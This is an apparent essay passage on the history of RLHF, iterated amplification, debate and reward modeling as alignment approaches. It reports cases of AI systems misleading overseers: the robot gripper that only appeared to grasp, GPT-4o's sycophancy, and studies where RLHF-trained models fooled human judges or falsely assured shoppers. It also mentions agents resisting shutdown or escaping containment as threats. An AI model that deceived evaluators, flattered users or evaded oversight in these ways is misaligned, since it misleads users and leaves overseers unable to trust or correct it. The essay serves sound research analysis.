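The researchers also changed the robot tasks to suit human judges. The standard versions penalise large torques, strong twisting forces at the robot's joints. People can't see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This was reasonable in a study of how much human feedback the method needs, since it made the comparison with the real reward fairer. But they were also removing part of the original goal because the overseer couldn't judge it. Outside a benchmark, people might care about forces they can't see, such as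 those that wear out an expensive robot.

### What the feedback cost

People saw very little of what the agent did. In an Atari run, they saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which add up to 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps. That is about half a percent, which fits the paper's figure of less than 1%. DeepMind's announcement and the abstract on the conference's web page both give a figure of about 0.1%.

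Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so about 5,000 labels took roughly five hours and cost $36. A day's training on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost $25. Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning a separate reward model had cut human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000. On that estimate, training an agent on one game with direct human rewards would have taken thousands of hours and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

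Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was already less to gain from reducing the number of labels, since the labels now cost about as much as the computing. But in their announcement of the work, Leike and colleagues wrote that the number of comparisons per task, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method could work on real-world problems.

### Endless rallies and a false grasp

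The researchers also tested what happened when they removed parts of the algorithm. In one test, they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, so its predictions became unreliable as the agent's behaviour changed. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

At the start of training, the agent plays badly and misses the ball, so the early comparisons can teach the reward model that missing is bad but may include few examples of winning a point. The researchers explained that the reward model captures only part of the real reward, and that maximising this part can produce bizarre behaviour. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Later work on frozen reward models returned to this problem.

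A person watching one of these rallies can see that nobody is scoring, so more comparisons would correct the reward model. This is why feedback throughout training helps.

The false grasp that OpenAI described on 13 June, the day after the paper appeared, is harder to fix. The overseer prefers a clip in which the gripper only appears, from the camera's angle, to hold the object over one in which the gripper is visibly empty. The reward model learns to predict this preference, its loss goes down, and the agent gets more reward for hiding the gap between the gripper and the object. Comparing another hundred pairs would only reinforce this behavior. The ensemble won't help either, since every model in it correctly predicts what the overseer will choose.

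OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by drawing lines in the scene to show depth, which gave the overseer better information and left the learning algorithm unchanged. This worked because they knew what a real grasp was, noticed that the robot wasn't doing it, and could think of a visual cue that would reveal the difference. In a 2016 essay on reward engineering, Christiano had asked what happens when an agent knows something relevant that its overseer doesn't. The gripper was a simple physical example, though the robot needn't have known it was fooling anyone, because training only had to favour movements that looked good on camera.

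### What the authors claimed

Christiano and colleagues began their paper with the difficulty of writing reward functions, which they linked to recent concerns about misalignment between human values and the goals of AI systems. They cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell, and the 2016 list of safety problems that Christiano and Amodei had helped to write. They wrote that successfully communicating our actual objectives to AI agents would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

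That sentence is a conditional claim about a step, not a claim that the experiments had communicated anyone's actual objectives, beyond a preference for backflips or high scores, or that communicating them would be enough. It remained in the conference version and in the February 2023 revision, after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous.

The word "solution" does appear in the introduction, where the authors list four properties they want in a solution to decision problems that lack a well-specified reward function. One is that it should work on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. This usefully extends what people can teach, since few of us could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, but it still limits them to behaviour they can recognise.

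The conclusion is mainly about cost. Christiano and colleagues claimed that learning from preferences could be scaled up economically, and called this a step towards practical uses of deep reinforcement learning on complex real-world tasks. They suggested that future work could make it more efficient and extend it to more tasks.

The paper ends with a more ambitious long-term goal, which is to make learning from preferences no more difficult than learning from a programmed reward, so that people can use powerful systems "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

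This sentence is the best evidence in the paper for reading RLHF as a candidate solution. It is about powerful systems and human values, and the only obstacle it mentions is that learning from preferences is still harder than learning from an ordinary reward. But it could also mean only that, if preferences were as easy to learn from as a game score, people would no longer have to choose simple goals just because those are the ones they can program. That would be true even if they still needed another method to check what a powerful system had done. I think this narrower meaning is more likely, given Christiano's earlier essays, but the paper alone gives no particular reason to choose it.

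"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" mentions one larger framework, saying that its work could count as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. That framework models a human and a robot as two players working to maximise the human's reward. In the paper's version, the human can act only by stating preferences. But the framework doesn't explain how a person could judge a task that is too hard for them.

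Amodei, Christiano and Ray were franker about the limits in OpenAI's announcement. They wrote that the algorithm can do no better than the evaluator's sense of which behaviour looks right, and that agents can learn to trick evaluators. They considered techniques like theirs a step towards safe AI systems, and thought these techniques could complement and extend reinforcement learning and imitation learning. They also said OpenAI and DeepMind would keep working together on long-term safety. All of this fits a view of RLHF as a component or a stopgap, but not as a complete solution. The announcement doesn't show which of the two they meant, because it doesn't name anything that RLHF would be a component of.

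DeepMind's announcement was similarly modest. Leike and colleagues called the work "one method" for telling a system what we want, and described its results as critical first steps. They hoped that people would one day give feedback in ordinary language. They overstated the method once, writing that the repeated feedback means "a human can spot and correct any undesired behaviours". People can correct only behaviours they notice, and OpenAI published a counterexample the next day.

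### Whether the silence matters

Neither the paper nor its two announcements offer a scheme for tasks that people can't judge. Critics can reasonably count this against the claim that the authors always offered RLHF as a component of a solution to alignment. The introduction cites a book about superintelligence as a reason for the research, and Christiano had already published his argument that direct supervision is reliable only when the overseer knows more than the agent about what is good. The discussion of future work was a natural place to mention this limit, but the authors wrote about efficiency instead. A machine-learning researcher could finish the paper believing that the main remaining task was to make RLHF more efficient and use it more widely.

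There are good explanations for leaving out iterated amplification. The paper was about whether deep reinforcement learning could work with a small amount of human feedback, and its experiments answered that question. Iterated amplification had no experiments behind it yet and would have been out of place in a conference paper about Atari. The two organisations may also have disagreed about what should come next, though this is speculation.

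So this omission is a reason not to attribute the component view to the paper. It is only weak evidence that the authors believed the opposite, since they didn't claim human judgment would be good enough for systems more capable than people.

The answer also differs from author to author. Christiano's slides and essays show that he saw feedback as part of something larger. Amodei signed OpenAI's admission that the method depends on the evaluator's intuition, so he knew about this limit, but the admission doesn't show how he hoped to overcome it. The 2017 texts don't show which view Leike, Martic and Legg held.

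### Later evidence on misled evaluators

OpenAI supported its warning about tricked evaluators with one published example, in which a robot's gripper only appeared to hold an object. RLHF has since become a standard way to train language models, whose mistakes can be much harder to spot than an empty gripper. Researchers have looked for the same failure in these models.

Some of the distortions are obvious. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, summarises earlier findings that training on preferences makes responses longer, and that length accounts for much of the measured improvement. Raters and reward models also favour responses that agree with the user. Developers can measure length and correct for it, so they can find that flaw in the feedback without a better overseer.

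In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw it three days after release. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, according to a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

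Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, but OpenAI released it because users had rated it well in trials. Many users then complained. The case shows that approval from real people can reward bad behaviour in a major product. It doesn't show that the behaviour was too hard for people to judge, since people who looked for flattery could find it.

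*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether training makes errors harder to catch. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In another, a model wrote short programs. The researchers knew the right answers and hired people to judge the models' work from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

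The judges accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training with a general-purpose reward model learned from public votes on chatbot responses, and 70.2% afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models barely became more accurate on either task, but they got better at inventing convincing evidence and at writing tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being lazy. However, the researchers only imitated human judgment when training the models to program, by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests.

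In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. It cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. Since a model mostly can't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, it can only learn to sound correct.

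They then repeated the experiment with full passages, a newer model that could read them, and a prompt that told the model to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. Chandna and colleagues attributed the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their own check makes this doubtful. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking didn't come back, so the newer model or the new prompt may also have mattered.

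Their critique covers less than its title suggests. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges, who had the passage in front of them and still accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. The critique does cast doubt on whether normal RLHF would produce such a model. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, some of the original researchers defended the missing passage as realistic, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. This is a fair point about the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer, and Christiano's 2016 argument was about agents that know more than their overseers.

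*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to that situation. The researchers studied AI shopping assistants that could see a table of each product's features, while the shopper could see only the price. They changed the table so that it showed the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, showed the product lacked it, or gave no information about it. They compared a model before and after RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

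When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the feature was there 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to different answers. They concluded that training had made it less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about what was true.

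This is stronger evidence than the question-answering experiment, because the assistant had the information that it misreported. However, the evidence comes from small models in a simulated shop, and another language model classified the assistant's claims. The assistant was also rewarded for immediate satisfaction. A shopper who rated the product after using it would know whether it had the feature, so later feedback might remove much of the incentive to lie. Delaying feedback is practical for a cheap television but much less practical for an economic policy, where the result may take years to appear and it may still be unclear what caused it.

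## What did iterated amplification and debate say direct human feedback could not do?

In their October 2018 paper on iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues also used economic policy as an example of a task that people can't teach a system just by judging its work. They sorted tasks by where the training signal comes from. For some tasks, a program can compute how well the system did. For others, a person has to demonstrate the task or judge the result. The rest are "beyond human scale", because no single person can do either.

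| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The system learns from examples of correct answers in the top row and from rewards in the bottom row. Christiano and colleagues listed RLHF in the bottom middle cell, next to driving "well", and cited the 2017 paper. They said researchers were beginning to explore this kind of training. They knew of no general method for the right-hand column.

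"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) proposed iterated amplification. Its abstract describes human judgments and demonstrations as "one solution" when an objective is hard to specify, but says this approach "fails if the task is too complicated for a human to directly evaluate". Christiano and Amodei had also worked on the 2017 paper "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences", which didn't discuss such tasks.

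Developers who can't measure what they want often reward a stand-in, such as how much bleach a cleaning robot uses. In the amplification paper's example, they want a system that benefits society in the long run, which is very hard to assess, so they reward users' reported satisfaction instead. An agent that maximises reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Reported satisfaction is itself human feedback, so the warning applies to RLHF as much as to hand-written rewards. OpenAI had a mild case of this problem with thumbs-up ratings in 2025.

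### How iterated amplification works

Christiano's 2016 essay described a cycle in which an agent learns from a person who works with copies of that agent. Christiano and colleagues turned this cycle into a training procedure to supply the missing signal.

In the 2018 version every task is a question, and four processes run side by side:

1. The program draws a question. The person asks a subquestion that would help, and a copy of the agent answers it. They do this a fixed number of times, then the person answers the original question. The program records every step.
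2. A second network, the human predictor, learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the answers.
3. The human predictor takes the person's place and works through many more questions with copies of the agent.
4. The agent learns from the resulting pairs of questions and answers. It learns to give in one go an answer that took the predictor and the copies several steps.

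The human predictor reduces human labour in much the same way as a reward model, by replacing the person most of the time. It only has to learn how to split up questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task.

At first the agent answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions they could manage alone. The agent learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the agent to answer slightly harder questions, and the agent learns to copy those answers too. If all goes well, the final agent approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would do. If every question led to three subquestions, for example, ten levels of subquestions would end in 59,049 questions at the bottom. Nobody has to work through the whole tree of questions, because at each stage copies of the agent answer the subquestions directly.

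AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, improves in a similar way to iterated amplification. It searches for better moves than its network would suggest, then trains the network on what it finds. But the rules of Go determine who won, while iterated amplification has no outside score. Its only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the subanswers.

### Eight shuffles from two sets of four

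One of the test tasks involved permutations. A permutation is a fixed rule for rearranging items, like shuffling cards the same way every time. Suppose the rule moves the card in position 3 to position 7, 7 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 9, and 9 back to 3. Where does the card in position 3 end up after eight shuffles?

We can answer this with two subquestions instead of applying the rule eight times. Four shuffles move a card from position 3 to position 2, and four more move it from position 2 to position 9, so the answer is 9. If σ is the permutation, then σ⁸(x) = σ⁴(σ⁴(x)). An odd number of shuffles needs one extra step at the end, as in σ⁹(x) = σ(σ⁴(σ⁴(x))).

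Questions about two or three shuffles don't require the agent's help, because the result of a single shuffle can be looked up. Once the agent has learned to answer those questions, it can help with four to seven shuffles, then with eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Errors build up from level to level. If the agent were right about four shuffles 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would give two right answers in a row only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that the joint answers at each level were slightly less accurate than the agent's own answers at the level below.

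The other four tasks were similar puzzles. The agent had to work out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label of a group of connected points. On all five tasks, it learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing.

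The main difference was that amplification required far less from the expert than ordinary supervised learning. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 consultations with the expert, depending on the task, rather than tens of millions of correct answers, because the expert only had to show how to break questions down. So the paper was also about reducing the amount of feedback needed, since no outside expert could have supplied tens of millions of answers.

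But the "expert" was a hand-coded algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments provided no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The algorithm was also given correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where one shuffle sends a card. The experiments showed that the training can be stable without an outside score, as long as someone already has a good way to break down the task, but they did not show whether anyone has one for designing a transit system.

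### Where a learned reward would fit

The agent in these experiments learned by supervised learning, without RLHF, which Christiano and colleagues listed as a simplification. They suspected that "in many important applications" they would instead learn a reward function from the person and the copies of the agent, then train the agent to maximise it.

Iterated amplification could be used in RLHF to help the person giving feedback. In the 2017 method, a person compared two video clips without help. With amplification, a person comparing two transit plans could first ask copies of the agent about each plan's cost, usefulness and risks. The rest of the 2017 algorithm could stay much the same.

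This remark is very strong evidence that by 2018 the authors saw reward learning as one component of a larger scheme. It doesn't show that they thought reward learning was indispensable, since their own experiments didn't use it. We also learn more about Amodei from it. In 2017 he had admitted that RLHF depends on the evaluator's judgment but hadn't named a way to overcome this limit. By the end of 2018 he had co-written two papers that each proposed one, although he may have come to this view after June 2017.

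### Can people break up hard tasks?

Iterated amplification assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of an agent to do better than one copy could. Christiano and colleagues thought this was likely for real tasks and sketched how it might work for comparing two transit designs. The person would ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost would lead to questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Some steps are value judgments, such as how to trade off costs now against costs later. Christiano and colleagues hoped the agent would learn the person's values from how the person made these judgments.

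The decomposition doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the agent together do 10% better than one, the agent still has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, and nobody has to manage conflicting interests among them. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though they have to coordinate parallel work and manage conflicting interests.

But some tasks may not be divisible into smaller ones like this. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes a different approach partly because people's decompositions are hard to scale to complex tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the critique of ALBA and its free variables, made a much more detailed objection in March 2018, before the amplification and debate papers appeared. Christiano's replies are a good record of what he did and didn't claim.

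Yudkowsky imagined a huge number of people who each work for one day and pass on messages. He supposed that each could learn algebra in a day, but not much more. He asked how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understood. In that case their good intentions wouldn't help much, because people who each operate one small part of a computer can't see what its program is doing and so can't ensure that it is harmless.

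Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he argued that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that did no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat the process. He accepted that amplification would work only if agents could become more capable in this way. He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky was really about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he wanted to test it on simple tasks where they expected different results.

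Yudkowsky also pointed out that checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is easy, but checking that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending out phone signals, is much harder. Amplification interested him because an exact imitation of a person would avoid this problem by having only the properties that the person has. A system that maximises a person's approval could have others. But he thought exact imitation was harder than surpassing people, and that an inexact imitation might quickly lose this benefit.

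Christiano didn't want to rely on exact imitation either. He planned to use a smarter overseer that could inspect the weaker agent's reasoning, as in his 2016 essay on reward engineering, along with techniques for finding situations in which an agent would behave badly. He considered both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

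This dispute matters more for RLHF because of the paper's later remark about learned rewards. An agent that maximises a reward instead of copying answers loses the advantage that interested Yudkowsky, and its safety depends more on what the overseer notices. Christiano called Yudkowsky's objections legitimate difficulties and replied that he didn't think anyone was claiming to have finished solving alignment. Amplification is therefore at most a candidate solution, and RLHF is one possible part of it.

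### Two agents and a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei had described another way to help the overseer. They came up with it while trying to understand amplification better, and also started from the problem that people may be unable to judge a complicated task directly.

In a debate, two agents each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them gave the most true, useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where you should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that your passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. You may not have thought of the passport, but you can follow the argument once someone makes it.

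The full case for Bali might involve thousands of points and counterpoints. The debate covers only one line of argument, but if both agents choose their best arguments, its result is evidence about the rest. This depends on what the researchers called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI safety via debate" explains the idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The paper replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It then analyzes what an agent with unlimited computing power could learn from such a judge.

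- Suppose the judge has to answer a question q alone, by computing H(q). The agent can learn only what the judge could already do. This corresponds to the class P, and the researchers compared it to supervised learning.
- Suppose the agent proposes an answer x and the judge checks it. The agent can now solve problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, written ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists". This corresponds to the class NP, and the researchers compared it to reinforcement learning.
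- Suppose another agent can reply with an objection y. A good answer now has to survive every objection, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀.
- If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

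For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. She also has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one must be wrong. If she claims 15 and 11, Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice has to split that in two as well. After at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, such as 93, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge only has to check the sums and notice that 93 is 3 times 31.

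This works because Bob knows where the lie is. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues called it only an analogy. They also pointed out that an amateur can see who won a game of Go between two experts without understanding their moves. But Go is a contest between two players, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems naturally take that form.

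"AI Safety via Debate" says that direct human feedback can train a system to do tasks that people can't perform but can judge, such as the backflip that a simulated robot learned in 2017. It compares these tasks to problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. For harder tasks, the human judge needs someone to point out the flaws in an answer.

Debate still uses a reward model. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as in the 2017 paper, and letting it judge most debates. They argued that this model doesn't need to be as smart as the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. The debaters also learn by reinforcement learning, so debate is closer to RLHF than the version of amplification tested in 2018 was. The main difference from RLHF is that the person judges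 a debate about the answer rather than the answer alone.

Debate also avoids one weakness of the basic version of amplification, which requires a person to think of useful subquestions. Doing so may be too hard for any human. In a debate, the opponent looks for the weak points in an argument and may be much more capable than the judge.

### Debating a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only a few pixels of each image. Given random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to reveal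 but couldn't lie about them.

When the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it, the honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Part of the gain came from an easier question, because the judge had to choose between only two digits instead of ten. But the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked.

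In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Those rates are still higher than the judge's accuracy with random pixels, but by much less than when the liar had to name a digit, which shows how much debate depends on making debaters commit to a claim.

It was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8. The researchers thought this was probably because the rules let players reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player couldn't show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

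A search program chose the players' moves, so the players needed no training. For each move, it tried 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore showed that honesty had an advantage in this game when both sides played very well, but it couldn't show whether agents would learn to be honest through training, or whether people would be good judges of arguments in words.

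Irving and colleagues discussed many ways debate could fail, and titled one section "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" People may reject a true argument because it conflicts with what they already believe. Some questions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence, and it's unclear whether a single line of argument can do this well. Agents might also become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start lying again.

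"AI safety via debate" concludes that debate does not address other safety problems, such as situations that differ from those in training, and that "a complete solution to safety" would need other algorithms as well. The paper presents debate as adding something to RLHF that is necessary for hard tasks, but does not claim that debate is enough.

### Are people good enough judges?

The digit experiment had no human judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that researchers needed to find out how well people would do as judges, and would need help from other fields.

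Irving and Askell began with learning people's values by asking them questions, as RLHF does. They wrote that if people answered every such question reliably, the only remaining uncertainties would be about the machine learning. But they immediately added that people have limited knowledge, limited reasoning ability and many biases. For example, deciding whether an injury resulted from malpractice may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Without this qualification, their statement would sound like a claim that RLHF is a candidate solution. They wrote that asking people directly worked "at least in simple cases", such as Atari games and simple robotics.

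"AI Safety via Debate" said that debate could amplify both the strengths and the weaknesses of its judges. A judge who can follow a good argument may reach conclusions they would never have reached alone, but a prejudiced judge may reward debaters for confirming the prejudice. The paper therefore suggested that debate might work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though it offered this as an intuition and left open whether people are above it.

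Their own informal trials had mixed results. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson believed the expert who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't notice, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers could solve a type of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several others who read the transcript identified the honest expert.

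These trials were too small to settle anything, so Irving and Askell proposed more careful experiments with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters would have to be good at lying, or honesty might win only because nobody had found the best dishonest strategy. Irving and Askell also suggested looking for unusually good judges, as Philip Tetlock had done with forecasters, and testing whether training helps. If debate didn't work, they wanted to find out early so that researchers would have more time to try something else.

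### Tests since 2018

OpenAI tested task decomposition on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). A program cut each book into chunks, and people wrote summaries of chunks for GPT-3, a large language model, to imitate. People then compared pairs of the model's own summaries so that the team could train it with RLHF. The same model summarised groups of its summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book.

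People compared these higher-level summaries by checking them against the lower-level summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that the ordinary approach would have cost over 50 times as much per piece of data.

Christiano and Leike managed the team, which described its method as a form of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. The method closely matches the 2018 remark about learned rewards. The team trained the model with RLHF at each level and decomposed the task so that people could judge the results. The largest model did significantly better with RLHF than with imitation alone, but the RLHF version also had more training data. In a fairer test on single chunks, once the model had learned from many demonstrations, collecting comparisons was a more efficient use of people's time than collecting more demonstrations.

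To evaluate the summaries, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which were not in the model's training data. They gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and over 15% a 5. On average, though, the summaries were much worse than human ones and often read like lists of events. Training on every level of the process did no better than training on only the opening chunks and the summary that combined them.

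Some errors came from the decomposition. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but the model couldn't see the rest of the chapter and reported a request for her hand in marriage. A chapter summary may also omit a mystery clue that seems unimportant until much later, or signs of growing love or resentment that are each too minor to include. Wu and colleagues wrote that task decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting" and that it was still unclear which tasks it suits.

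This partly supports Yudkowsky's worry that overall understanding can be lost when each worker sees only a small part. But a fixed program divided the books, so the experiment didn't test how well a person could do by choosing subquestions, such as what the hand was for. The team also left out the step of training a single model to produce the final answer directly, in this case a summary from the whole book.

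Irving has also returned to the theory of debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites their papers on "doubly-efficient debate" (2023) and on avoiding obfuscation (2025).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adds evidence about human judges from five experiments with 507 people, using questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Overall, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. If debate had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

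This is encouraging, but people still gave the wrong answer more than two times in five. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this comparison provides no statistical evidence of an effect. This is a serious gap because Irving and Askell thought nobody could trust debate unless judges' ability generalised to new questions.

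AI judges had mixed results. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time. But those judges could be swayed by the order and length of answers and could favour their own output, and the same biases could affect how they judge debates.

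In Irving and colleagues' plan, the reward model would learn from people's verdicts on debates, including any consistent mistakes. The results for general-purpose models like GPT-5.2 and Claude therefore don't directly test the plan.

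## Was reward modeling proposed in 2018 as the whole solution?

In November 2018 Leike and colleagues published the research agenda that comes closest to offering human feedback as the whole solution to alignment. They hoped one method, reward modeling, would remove an entire class of safety problems and keep working for superhuman agents. But they also wrote that it might not succeed, and that on some tasks people would need help to use its basic form.

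These statements are consistent because they refer to two different methods. Reward modeling is RLHF in which users can also give demonstrations or examples of the goal as feedback. Recursive reward modeling applies reward modeling repeatedly. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling as a candidate solution, with basic reward modeling as its main component.

### One method for a whole class of problems

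The agenda was about design specification problems, which arise when an agent's incentives differ from what the user wants. For example, an agent might stop people from switching it off, do damage unrelated to its task, cheat when nobody is watching, escape the system that contains it, or create other agents to help it.

Leike and colleagues argued that the right reward function would deal with all of these problems, without a separate fix for each, because it would either give the agent no reason to behave this way or penalise it for doing so. They therefore meant reward modeling to be "a one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems".

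They supported this ambition with a short proof. A history is a full record of what an agent has observed and done. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants and avoids all the problems above. If H isn't empty, we can define a reward function that checks every few steps whether the agent's history is in H, and gives a reward only if it is. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will behave as the user wants, so a suitable reward function exists.

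The proof doesn't help anyone find that function. By similar reasoning, there is a function that labels every chess position as won, lost or drawn, though nobody can compute it in practice. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the reward model would still have to be big enough to represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly. The agent would then have to learn behaviour close enough to H.

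They also didn't aim to solve every safety problem. They compared their goal to physics, which has no single theory of all the forces but is good enough to get people to the moon. They wanted "a minimal viable product that suffices to achieve agent alignment in practice". A minimal viable product is a software industry term for the simplest version that does the job. But "suffices" is a strong word, and its use here is the best evidence in the agenda that they hoped to solve alignment as they defined it, for one agent and one user.

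The 2018 paper "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" warned readers not to take its agenda as "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment". The agenda was meant to identify research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling could be a scalable solution. The paper considered reward modeling the most promising direction, but reviewed several others that people could pursue in parallel or combine with it.

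The warning rules out reading the paper as a claim to have a complete solution, but reward modeling could still have been proposed as a candidate for one, since people can hope a method will be enough without being sure it will work. The paper's discussion of tasks that people can't judge is more informative, and it depends on two assumptions.

### Learning intentions

Leike and colleagues assumed that machine learning can capture a user's intentions accurately enough. They argued that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They thought the problem might get easier with more capable agents, which may pick up concepts like fairness and cooperation while learning to do other things.

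A reward model can be accurate on ordinary behaviour and still not be accurate enough to train an agent. A program that mislabels one cat photo in a hundred is still useful, because nobody chose the photos to fool it. But an agent that trains against a reward model is effectively searching for whatever the model scores highly, including its mistakes.

Wei Dai, who has written a lot about alignment, raised another problem in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (2018), Vika's LessWrong post announcing the agenda. People's judgments are reliable only in a limited range of situations, and a powerful AI could quickly change the user's surroundings beyond that range. Dai compared such a user to an AI whose goals make sense for a narrow set of inputs and are partly random outside it. If a second AI pursued those goals outside that set, a naive definition of alignment would still count it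 as aligned with the first.

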